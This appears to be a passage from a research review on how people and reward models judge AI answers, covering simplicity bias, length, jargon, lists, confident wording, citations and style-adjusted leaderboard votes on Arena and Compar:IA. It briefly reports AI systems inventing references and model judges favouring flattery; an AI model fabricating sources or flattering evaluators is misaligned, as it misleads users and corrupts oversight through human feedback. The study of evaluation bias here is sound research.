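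These findings suggest that evaluators may sometimes see a longer answer as the simpler one. For example, an answer that traces a person's tiredness and weight loss to depression has more parts than one that lists two unrelated problems, but it gives both symptoms a single cause. Evaluators may not be aware that simplicity influences them. Only 11% of participants in the first experiment and 8% in the second mentioned it when explaining their choice, so asking evaluators for their reasons would probably miss much of the preference.

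People also tend to overlook what an explanation rules out. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, whereas worn gears would only make the clock run slow and a winding malfunction would only make it skip hours. The table compares two complete explanations, assuming that the three causes are independent and equally common.

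| How common each problem is | Spring-plugs only | Gears and winding only | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% | Spring-plugs, by 4 to 1 |
| 80% of clocks | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% | Gears and winding, by 4 to 1 |

When the problems are common, the spring-plug explanation is unlikely because it requires two of them to be absent. In three studies, the 982 participants tended to ignore such absences even though the options stated them, which could lead them to prefer the less likely explanation. This preference weakened when the scenario drew attention to the absences, for instance by describing them as causes with effects of their own.

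Something similar could happen with "Is coffee good for you?" An answer that recommends coffee without qualification assumes that the asker doesn't have hypertension, isn't pregnant and sleeps well. If each of these were true of 80% of askers, independently of the others, all three would be true of only 51%. An evaluator who considered only the benefits mentioned in the answer would overestimate how many people it suits.

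### How strong the preference should be

*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preference for simplicity with the Bayesian standard. The researchers showed 202 online participants two black shapes and ten red dots scattered around a hidden point, and asked which shape contained the point. In one version, the shapes were a single spot and a line. The hidden point could be anywhere along the line, so the line was compatible with dots in many places. If the dots were equally far from both shapes, the spot was therefore the better bet, for the same reason that doubling beat the family of 100 rules.

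The researchers identified four features that make a shape more flexible and estimated how much each influenced people's choices. On their scale, 0 means people ignored the feature and 1 means they gave it the ideal weight.

| Feature that adds flexibility | Average human response (ideal = 1) |
|---|---|
| More dimensions, as in a line compared with a spot | 4.66 |
| Curvature of the shape near the dots | 2.21 |
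| Best-fitting point at the end of a line | 1.12 |
| Greater length | 0.23 |

Participants gave the difference between a line and a spot more than four times its ideal weight, but gave length only about a quarter of its ideal weight. Those whose weights were closer to the ideal tended to make more correct choices, especially in the version with the spot. A preference for simplicity therefore helped in this task when it was the right strength.

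In a second experiment, Piasini and colleagues told people to choose whichever shape was closest to the dots. Flexibility was now irrelevant, but people still favored the simpler shapes. *How Occam's Razor Guides Human Inference* (2022), an earlier account of the research, reports that artificial neural networks did not show this bias on tasks where it was harmful. People evaluating AI answers might likewise reward simplicity even when told to judge only accuracy.

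The result may not generalize far because the study used only four pairs of shapes, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out. The reviewer also questioned whether being sensitive to these features amounts to preferring simpler shapes. In their reply to the reviews of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, the researchers said that people do choose the simpler shape more often when both fit equally well, but acknowledged that "preference" is hard to define here.

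### When people want a more complex explanation

People don't always prefer fewer causes. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) discusses an earlier experiment by Zemla and colleagues that used real questions, such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. Some explanations gave one set of reasons, such as exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural families. Others added longer lifespans and wealthy couples who could afford the fines. Participants preferred the explanations with more reasons.

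Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, which they call complexity matching. In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a university's successful year. Some read only that the university had entered a national top twenty for the first time. Others also read about its graduates' job prospects and the new students' grades. People rated how complex a satisfying explanation would be on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 4.95 for events described with one detail and 5.59 for events described with three.

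The difference of 0.64 points is only about a third of a standard deviation, and a simple reason for it is that three facts usually need more explaining than one. But Lim and Oppenheimer also report complexity matching both when people wrote their own explanations and when they judged other people's. In a fourth study, they varied whether an event's details were consistent with one another, instead of the number of details, and found the same pattern.

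*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that this preference also depends on how the causes are arranged. In a study of 544 adults, the preference for one cause over two was strongest when people had two independent effects to explain. It was modest when the two causes acted together to produce a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. The factor of four from 2007 comes from one kind of problem, so applying it to AI answers in general would be a mistake.

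Complexity matching could bias evaluators against the more careful answer to an underspecified question. "Is coffee good for you?" is short and mentions no complications, so evaluators may expect a short, uncomplicated reply. An answer that distinguishes between healthy people, pregnant women and people with hypertension might seem excessive, even though the complications are real and the asker didn't mention them. Lim and Oppenheimer varied the details of an event rather than what a question left out, so this prediction still needs a test.

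### Ease of reading and familiarity

A simple explanation is usually easier to follow than a complex one, so it is hard to tell whether people like it because it involves fewer causes or because it takes less effort to understand. Psychologists call the ease of reading and understanding something processing fluency. People can mistake this ease for a sign that a statement is true.

Familiarity is one source of fluency. People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even without new evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and a common explanation is that the statement is easier to read the second time. An evaluator who has often read that coffee is rich in antioxidants might find an answer that repeats this claim more convincing than an equally accurate answer about a less familiar effect of coffee.

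*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* suggests that people may prefer explanations with fewer causes largely because they are easier to understand. In its experiments, people sometimes rated simpler explanations as more probable than the evidence justified. This bias disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly without changing the number of causes. It also disappeared after people had seen several similar scenarios.

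Seeing a claim again makes it more believable, but practice with a type of problem seems to have helped people here consider complex explanations fairly. With experience, evaluators might therefore become better at judging complicated answers but also more inclined to believe claims they have often read.

The evidence conflicts on how people reach their judgments. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 people to rate a one-disease explanation and a two-disease explanation on 100-point scales. The one-disease explanation scored about 36 points higher, both for how probable it was and for how satisfying it was. Participants also thought a randomly chosen alien was more likely to have the single disease (33% on average) than to have both of the other two diseases (23%). By contrast, the re-evaluation found that people overestimated the initial probability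 of the complex explanation because of mathematical errors.

In the 2022 study, the simple explanation kept a 27-point lead even after the researchers accounted for people's own estimates of how common the diseases were and how likely they were to produce the symptoms. Giving participants these probabilities in a second study weakened the effect of simplicity on ratings of probability but barely changed ratings of satisfaction. An evaluator asked which of two AI answers is "better" could be reporting either judgment, so the wording of the question may affect how much simplicity counts.

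*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies, with 766 participants, in which people used simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was efficiency. This suggests that people don't favor simple explanations mainly to save effort. Participants generally combined simplicity with information about probability, and those who used simplicity tended to be slower but more accurate. Telling evaluators to take their time might therefore increase their reliance on simplicity, though in these studies that would often have helped.

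Both accounts may be partly right, because ease and probability often go together. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* cites research in which people learned straight-line relationships faster than ones that rise and fall. When both fit the data, the straight line is often more probable as well as easier to learn. To separate the two influences, researchers need cases where the more probable explanation is harder to follow, or where they can make it easier to follow without changing the causes it proposes.

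### From imaginary diseases to AI answers

In both the disease experiments and comparisons of AI answers, two explanations fit what the person has said, and the evaluator has to pick one. The missing information in the experiments is how common the causes are, which is the same for everybody, whereas with underspecified questions it often depends on the asker. Supplying joint probabilities corrected most of the students' mistakes, but an evaluator couldn't tell from any general statistic whether a particular coffee drinker has hypertension.

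The experiments also varied little besides the causes in the explanations, whereas AI answers differ in length, style, confidence and content. None of these studies asked people to choose between AI answers that differed only in how simple or familiar their pattern was, so it is unclear how much simplicity or familiarity affects votes on AI answers.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested whether language models could find the simplest set of hypotheses to explain observations about invented creatures. For example, if three creatures called dalpists all have some property, the best hypothesis is that all dalpists have it. To check their automatic measure of hypothesis quality, Sun and Saparov asked three people with graduate degrees in science or engineering to choose the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions.

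The annotators' choices matched the automatic measure 79% of the time. However, Sun and Saparov had told them to choose the hypothesis that explained the observations and was as concise as possible, so the result shows that people can recognize simplicity when asked to look for it, not that they prefer it spontaneously. Even under those instructions, a rule based on length alone matched the annotators' choices only 51% of the time.

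The annotators also agreed well with one another. Their kappa was 0.75, versus an estimated 0.1 to 0.2 for the evaluators who compared GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sun and Saparov's questions were narrower, and their instructions told annotators how to choose between hypotheses that seemed equally good.

A direct test would use pairs of accurate answers with the same length, tone and reading difficulty, where one answer gives a single root cause and the other gives two. Some participants would first read material that made one of these patterns familiar. To also count how often participants choose an answer that doesn't suit the asker, researchers would record each asker's situation and include cases where the two-cause answer suits the asker better.

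## Experiments on length, style, confidence and contradiction in AI answers

An evaluator can see at a glance that one answer is longer than another, has a bulleted list or sounds more certain. Working out which answer is more accurate, or which would suit the asker, takes more effort. Length, layout and tone are surface cues, which can sway a judgment without making the answer better.

To measure the effect of a cue such as length or confidence, researchers vary it and try to keep the rest of the answer the same. People usually judge one answer at a time in these experiments, and the questions have known correct answers, so the results may not apply when people choose between two defensible answers.

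### Choosing between two versions of an answer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between paired answers made to differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as a list), jargon, flattery or vagueness. In a sample pair about exercise, the plain version has "healthy blood pressure" and the version with jargon has "hemodynamic homeostasis".

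GPT-4o made each pair by rewriting an ordinary answer to add the feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. People compared the two rewritten versions and never saw the original. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, such as smoothing its prose, but these changes are likely to affect both versions because both were rewritten.

Evaluators from Prolific judged 100 pairs for each of four features. Three people judged each pair, and they could declare a tie. The vagueness pairs were about research on language processing, so members of the research team judged those. The vagueness result is weaker evidence because these judges knew what they were testing. The table compares people's choices with those of model judges and reward models.

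| Feature added | How often people preferred the version with the feature | How often models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% (reward models) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% (reward models) |
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% (reward models) |
| Flattery | about 50% | about 75–85% (model judges) |
| Vagueness | well below the models' rate | about 61% (reward models) |

People liked lists but tended to reject extra length and jargon, which the reward models accepted much more often. The percentages for people appear to leave out pairs without a majority for either version. The figure for length, for example, works out to 30 of 89 pairs.

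Evaluators didn't agree much about length. On the 89 length pairs, an average of 71.9% of them sided with the majority, slightly below the roughly 74% expected if everyone voted at random and declared a tie 10% of the time. The average for flattery was 74.1%. The even split on flattery could mean that people didn't care about it, or that some enjoyed it and others found it irritating.

For the length pairs, GPT-4o had to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words could add little. The result shows that people dislike padding, but they might still prefer a longer answer that covers more of the people who might be asking. The jargon result may depend on who was judging, since a specialist might have made the opposite choice. GPT-4o wrote the technical version for readers with technical skills and the plain version for non-experts, and it's often unclear from the question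 which kind of reader is asking.

In their appendix, Bharadwaj and colleagues print the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This may be a copying mistake, but it leaves some doubt about how they made the unstructured versions, and so about the structure result.

### Reading answers that contradict each other

In an experiment on answers that differ in what they claim, researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers edited the passages to make similar points about universities and research institutions.

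Participants rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale and answered three questions about what they had read. The researchers estimated that contradictions lowered the capacity rating by 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension by 0.13, both small effects. The comprehension gain appeared only after they controlled for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct, and it held for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Some participants said the contradictions had made them stop and read more carefully.

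Contradictions also made people less likely to follow the AI. Everyone had guessed the answer before reading. Among people whose guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 of 57 switched to it after reading a single passage or several that agreed. When two of three passages named one country and the third named the other, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

This caution doesn't seem to have depended on whether the majority was correct. Eleven of 38 people (29%) resisted a correct majority, and five of 16 (31%) resisted an incorrect one. Some participants chose the passage that matched what they already believed, while others chose the one that seemed more logical or fluent.

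The experiment used a single question with one correct answer, so any contradiction meant that at least one passage was wrong. Most participants who noticed the contradiction took it as a sign that the AI didn't understand the subject. If people drew the same conclusion from a "yes" and a "no" to "Is coffee good for you?", they would underrate both answers, since each could be right for different askers. But the contradiction might instead lead them to notice that the question is incomplete. The experiment doesn't show which reaction is more common.

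### Explanations and sources

People who see only one answer have to judge it by what accompanies it, such as an explanation or links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people submitted the wrong answer in nine of those 13.

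One question was about putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the amount on each following square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant initially accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the error and submitted the right number.

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and the researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

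| What came with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. As a result, people given a bare answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

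Adding an explanation increased agreement in both cases. It also raised people's ratings of how well Theta justified its answer, from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. On average, people found explanations of wrong answers as convincing as explanations of right ones.

Sources were more useful. When an answer had no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click.

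Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant. Links would presumably do more harm when an AI system invents its references, as some have. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that plausible-looking citations and fluent prose hid errors from people who evaluated several models' answers over three rounds. Evaluators also relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, but the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so density may not have been the cause.

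Contradictions within an explanation helped people spot errors, but only modestly. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which make Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Because the contradictions arose naturally, and in only three questions, other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

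Explanations don't always make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received AI advice rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7, with or without an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation raised confidence from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right. People in the 2026 experiment may have had less room to become more confident. The AI's certainty did affect their confidence, which averaged about 5.9 when that certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

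### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Across two experiments, they asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which most participants couldn't have answered alone. The finding about length comes from the second experiment, in which 179 of the participants read explanations of three lengths, each with three levels of expressed confidence.

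This seems to conflict with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people usually chose the shorter version, but the two groups of participants had different tasks. People who see a padded answer next to a concise one with the same content can tell that the extra words add nothing. Without that comparison, they may take the length as a sign of knowledge. Asking which answer is better is also different from asking how likely an answer is to be correct. Until researchers compare the two tasks directly, it would be unwise to assume that a cue that makes a single answer more believable also makes people choose that answer over another.

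Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggest that people might catch errors best in medium-length answers. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems with answers from GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, and asked whether each answer was correct. Eight answers were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had changed the conclusion but kept the reasoning. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

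| Length of the AI's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) |
| Medium | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) |
| Long | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |

People did much worse when the AI was wrong. Even at medium length, they did only about as well as chance.

The apparent advantage of medium length is based on very little data. Only seven wrong answers were spread over the three lengths, so one easy problem could produce the peak. The intervals for medium and short answers also overlap. Friedman and colleagues sorted existing answers into thirds by word count rather than writing each answer at several lengths, so the short and long answers were about different problems. Their "long" answers were at most 150 words, so the results don't apply to the much longer replies that people often receive.

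### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Their annotators saw two outputs side by side but rated each separately. One group marked errors, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

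The annotators missed some factual errors, and they missed more in assertive outputs. They also thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores, though Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether people rated outputs highly because they were assertive or thought them assertive because they were good. Besides changing the tone, the hidden instructions to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to exclude the refusals from their main analysis. The models they used, such as Llama 2, are now several generations old, so the error rates are mostly of historical interest.

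Later experiments tested whether cautious wording could help people judge answers. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Explanations began with an expression of doubt when confidence was low and certainty when it was high. This brought people's confidence in the answers closer to the model's and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

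*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports similar results from a puzzle game in which one partner describes where a piece should go and the other places it. The researchers showed 210 people the exchange and asked how likely the piece was to be in the right place. When the partner sent a generic confirmation, people gave an average rating of 77.6 out of 100 and rated wrong placements as highly as right ones. When the partner hedged, the average fell to 56.1, and people rated right placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones. People who could see the board did about as well, with a gap of 26.6 points.

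Tone alone doesn't explain this improvement. In an exploratory "self-hedged" version with 42 people, the messages sounded just as unsure, but the gap between right and wrong placements was only 8.8 points. Expressions of doubt probably help only if they appear mainly where the errors are.

An answer to an underspecified question can sound uncertain because the asker's circumstances are unknown, even when the facts are clear. For example, "Coffee is fine for most people, but it may not be if you have hypertension" sounds less certain than "Coffee is good for you". If evaluators treat this uncertainty as doubt about the facts, they will penalize the more careful answer. These experiments varied how sure an answer sounded about the facts, so they don't show whether people do this.

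### Why people rely on surface cues

A common explanation for these results is that checking an answer's content takes effort, so people judge by features that are easier to see. Hosking and colleagues suggest that annotators look for shortcuts, which makes them more likely to judge by fluency or complexity than by factual accuracy. Their annotators agreed much more about refusals, which are obvious, than about factual errors (0.94 versus 0.64 on a measure that corrects for chance). Refusals also affected quality scores the most, while factual errors affected them much less. This fits the explanation, although a refusal is also a serious failing for someone who wants an answer.

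In Kim and colleagues' data, participants who clicked on a source while answering a question spent an average of 2.11 minutes on it and were right 60.1% of the time. When they didn't click, they spent 1.08 minutes and were right 49.2% of the time. Every participant received $3.75 whatever they answered, so they had no financial reason to spend the extra minute. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison have even less reason, since checking sources lowers their hourly pay.

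First impressions may also affect judgments. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an output that the model had written for a different request. Annotators correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also judged it less factual, even though they were told to assess the facts regardless of the request. Oliveira and colleagues likewise found that evaluators confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. Asking about each criterion separately may therefore not produce independent judgments.

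When a question is underspecified, evaluators can't look up who is asking, so they might rely on surface cues even more than people did in these experiments.

Collecting more votes reduces random error but not bias toward longer answers. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes longer answers. If 30% of evaluators choose the longer answer and the rest are evenly split, the model with longer answers will win 65% of comparisons (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), however many people vote.

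### When a cue is evidence of quality

Using a cue can be sensible if it usually goes with quality. A longer answer may cover more cases, and a writer who knows the technical terms may know the subject. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, someone who always picks it will be right 70% of the time with almost no work.

Hosking and colleagues found that complexity was a useful sign of accuracy but assertiveness was misleading. When the researchers checked the outputs themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the more complex ones. They also found fewer errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although people thought the cautious outputs contained more.

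Votes on ordinary answers can't show whether style biases voters or is a sign of quality, because length, layout and content vary together. *What Wins a Vote* (2026) notes this limitation in an earlier analysis that adjusted a public comparison site's rankings for style.

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a cue, such as a confident tone, from the effect of the content by assigning the cue independently. *Critical or Compliant* (2025) randomly gave explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not they contained an error. The researchers swapped words such as "might" and "definitely" and checked that this didn't affect length. If people then miss more errors in the confident versions, the tone must be responsible. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a related design for fact-checking. The researchers first produced answers with more or less detail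 in a neutral tone, then varied the confidence, because the more detailed answers might otherwise have also sounded more certain.

To tell whether a cue improves judgment, researchers also need to know which answer is right. Kim and colleagues could show that sources helped because they varied the links separately from the correctness of the answer. If the sources had only made people more trusting, agreement would have risen for wrong answers too. An equivalent experiment on underspecified questions would vary an answer's length separately from whether it suits a known asker. None of these experiments did that.

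Comparing ordinary answers with rewritten ones gives a rough idea of which features people like for their own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of ordinary answers from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, people chose the answer with jargon 20.9% of the time. People may therefore have chosen ordinary answers with jargon partly for other features, such as more expert content. But the evaluators and questions differed between the two sets, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may also notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

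For lists, the change went the other way. People chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the ordinary pairs where only one answer had one, and in about 90% of the rewritten pairs. They apparently like the layout itself, which isn't necessarily a mistake, since a list can make information easier to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people which version they preferred and why, but didn't test whether lists helped them use the information more quickly or accurately.

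## Votes on public comparison sites and in deployed products

On public comparison sites, people ask their own questions and vote on ordinary answers from competing models. These votes cover far more questions than any experiment, but a feature that predicts votes may influence voters or may just be more common in answers that are better for other reasons.

### How the sites work

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking, which Arena computes with a Bradley–Terry model. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users, over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

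Because the voter is also the asker, someone with hypertension who asks "Is coffee good for you?" can vote for the answer about blood pressure. But unless the asker mentioned the condition, a developer who reads the vote later can't tell why that answer won. Askers may not know all the context either, so a person with undiagnosed hypertension would probably vote as a healthy person would.

Nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct, and people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Users also decide whether to visit the site, what to ask and whether to vote. Arena's totals work out to about one vote for every nine conversations, although some of its modes don't involve voting. If visitors are younger and healthier than other coffee drinkers, the answer about antioxidants will win by more than it would in the general population.

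Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under codenames, often in several variants. If a company tests five equally good variants and publishes the highest score, that score will be too high by about 1.2 standard errors on average, unless the site collects new votes first.

### Votes on question-and-answer forums

Researchers studied similar votes before chatbots became popular. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analyzed data from 250 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The asker can accept one answer, and other users can vote answers up or down. Answers with higher scores appear nearer the top of the page.

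An answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply were the strongest predictors of people's choices. Both mattered more as the number of answers grew. An answer's word count was slightly negatively associated with votes, so people seem to have favored answers that were longer than their rivals rather than long answers in general. Readability, links and the writer's reputation mattered little. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it.

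Burghardt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people used simple cues instead of evaluating every answer. They acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the cues from quality, and that people who vote later, when there are more answers, may differ from those who vote early.

Comparison sites remove some of these cues by showing only two answers and hiding other people's votes. However, the Stack Exchange askers relied on position and word share even more than the voters did. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that askers were less able to recognize a correct answer, since users needed some reputation on the site before they could vote. Comparison sites get their votes from askers, who know their own situation best but may know less about the subject.

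The correlation between an answer's score and whether the asker accepted it was only 0.1 to 0.2. It could be this low partly because an asker can judge whether an answer fits their own problem, while other voters judge whether it would help people in general.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, described a way to adjust the ranking for style. They added differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

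P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γd))

Here, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that difference predicts votes. The regression estimates γ together with the models' scores. For length, d starts as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Li and colleagues adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists, each with its own γ.

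Suppose models A and B are equally good, but voters pick the longer answer 65% of the time. If A writes the longer answer in 80% of comparisons, it wins 59% of them (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35). An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would put A ahead by about 63 points on the scale these sites typically use, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The length-adjusted model would attribute the whole lead to length and give A and B equal scores.

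The votes would look the same if people ignored length but the longer answers were more complete. The adjustment would then remove an advantage that A deserved. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. They describe their analysis as observational and say they hope to run randomized trials.

The adjustment also requires each model's answers to vary in style. If model A faced only model B and A's answers were always longer by the same proportion, the regression couldn't separate a preference for A from a preference for length.

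When Li and colleagues first applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena still extends a Bradley–Terry model to control for style, and its text leaderboard data for 16 July 2026 included both raw and style-controlled rankings. The regression in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* uses votes from inside a chat product and also adjusts for loading time, presumably because people may favor an answer that appears sooner.

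### Formatting and vocabulary on Compar:IA

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote*, by one researcher at Compar:IA and two at a Paris university, analyzes 137,293 French-language votes from the site's July 2026 data release. The researchers left out ties and kept one vote per conversation. They measured only the text visible when the user voted, since 11% of the conversations continued afterward.

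The researchers put differences in formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary into a Bradley–Terry regression with 116 models. The table shows how the odds of winning changed when an answer was one standard deviation above its rival on a feature.

| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting features | With all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
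| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These associations are modest. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%, and a 16.8% increase raises it to 53.9%.

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because answers with one kind of formatting tend to have others, and longer answers have more formatting. The estimate for lists falls almost to zero, although people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment chose the version with more structure about 90% of the time. These results are compatible because the experiment compared answers that differed mainly in structure, whereas the regression estimates what lists add after accounting for bold text, headings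 and length.

The choice of features may also explain why the Compar:IA results appear to disagree with those from Arena, where Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. Length was also the strongest predictor on Compar:IA when the researchers combined it with only the formatting features. It became weaker when they added the vocabulary and sentence measures, some of which overlap with length.

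The researchers measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. The share of distinct words in a whole answer would fall as the answer got longer, since common words repeat. The windowed measure was almost unrelated to length, and its association with votes remained when they removed common function words (+11.7%) or capitalized words (+13.3%). The measure may still reflect specific, technical content rather than elegant writing.

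Much of the raw pattern came from differences between models. Before the researchers accounted for which model wrote each answer, the figures were 29.1% for bold text and 32.3% for vocabulary variety. The adjustment matters because models that use a lot of bold text may win for other reasons. But it removes only stable differences between models, and a model might also use more bold text on the questions it answers well.

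When users had sent at least two messages before voting, the association with bold text fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the association with vocabulary variety changed little (16.2% to 13.7%). One possible reason is that users supply missing context in later messages and then judge how well each model responds to it. The researchers didn't test this, and people who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't or ask different questions.

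The association with bold text was also larger for requests for advice (38.9%) than for explanations (26.7%). Advice often depends on the asker's circumstances, so the difference might mean that layout matters more when a question is underspecified. However, the advice group contained only 2,618 votes, and the researchers sorted requests with keyword rules that they hadn't validated.

#### Whether the adjusted ranking is better

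The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The live leaderboard adjusts for style by default. As of 27 July 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

To check whether the adjustment works, the researchers compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on user votes. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The differences could be due to chance. The comparison doesn't cover the largest changes, because GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508 weren't among the 38 models.

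A higher correlation would not have settled the matter for underspecified questions either, because such tests mostly measure whether a model can find a correct answer, while a user may reasonably prefer the answer that is easier to use. *What Wins a Vote* recommends publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers.

The data have no user identifiers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a few frequent voters had a large influence or whether the same person voted consistently.

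### Citations

Scientific answers also have visible references. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a collection of researchers' votes on AI answers to scientific questions. Their regression included the number of citations, the variety and age of the sources, the length of the answer, and how much of its content was missing from the other answer.

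They measured variety with entropy, the same formula Srikanth and colleagues used for interpretations. An answer with eight citations has an entropy of 3 bits if each citation is to a different source, but about 1.5 bits if five are to one source and the other three are to three different sources.

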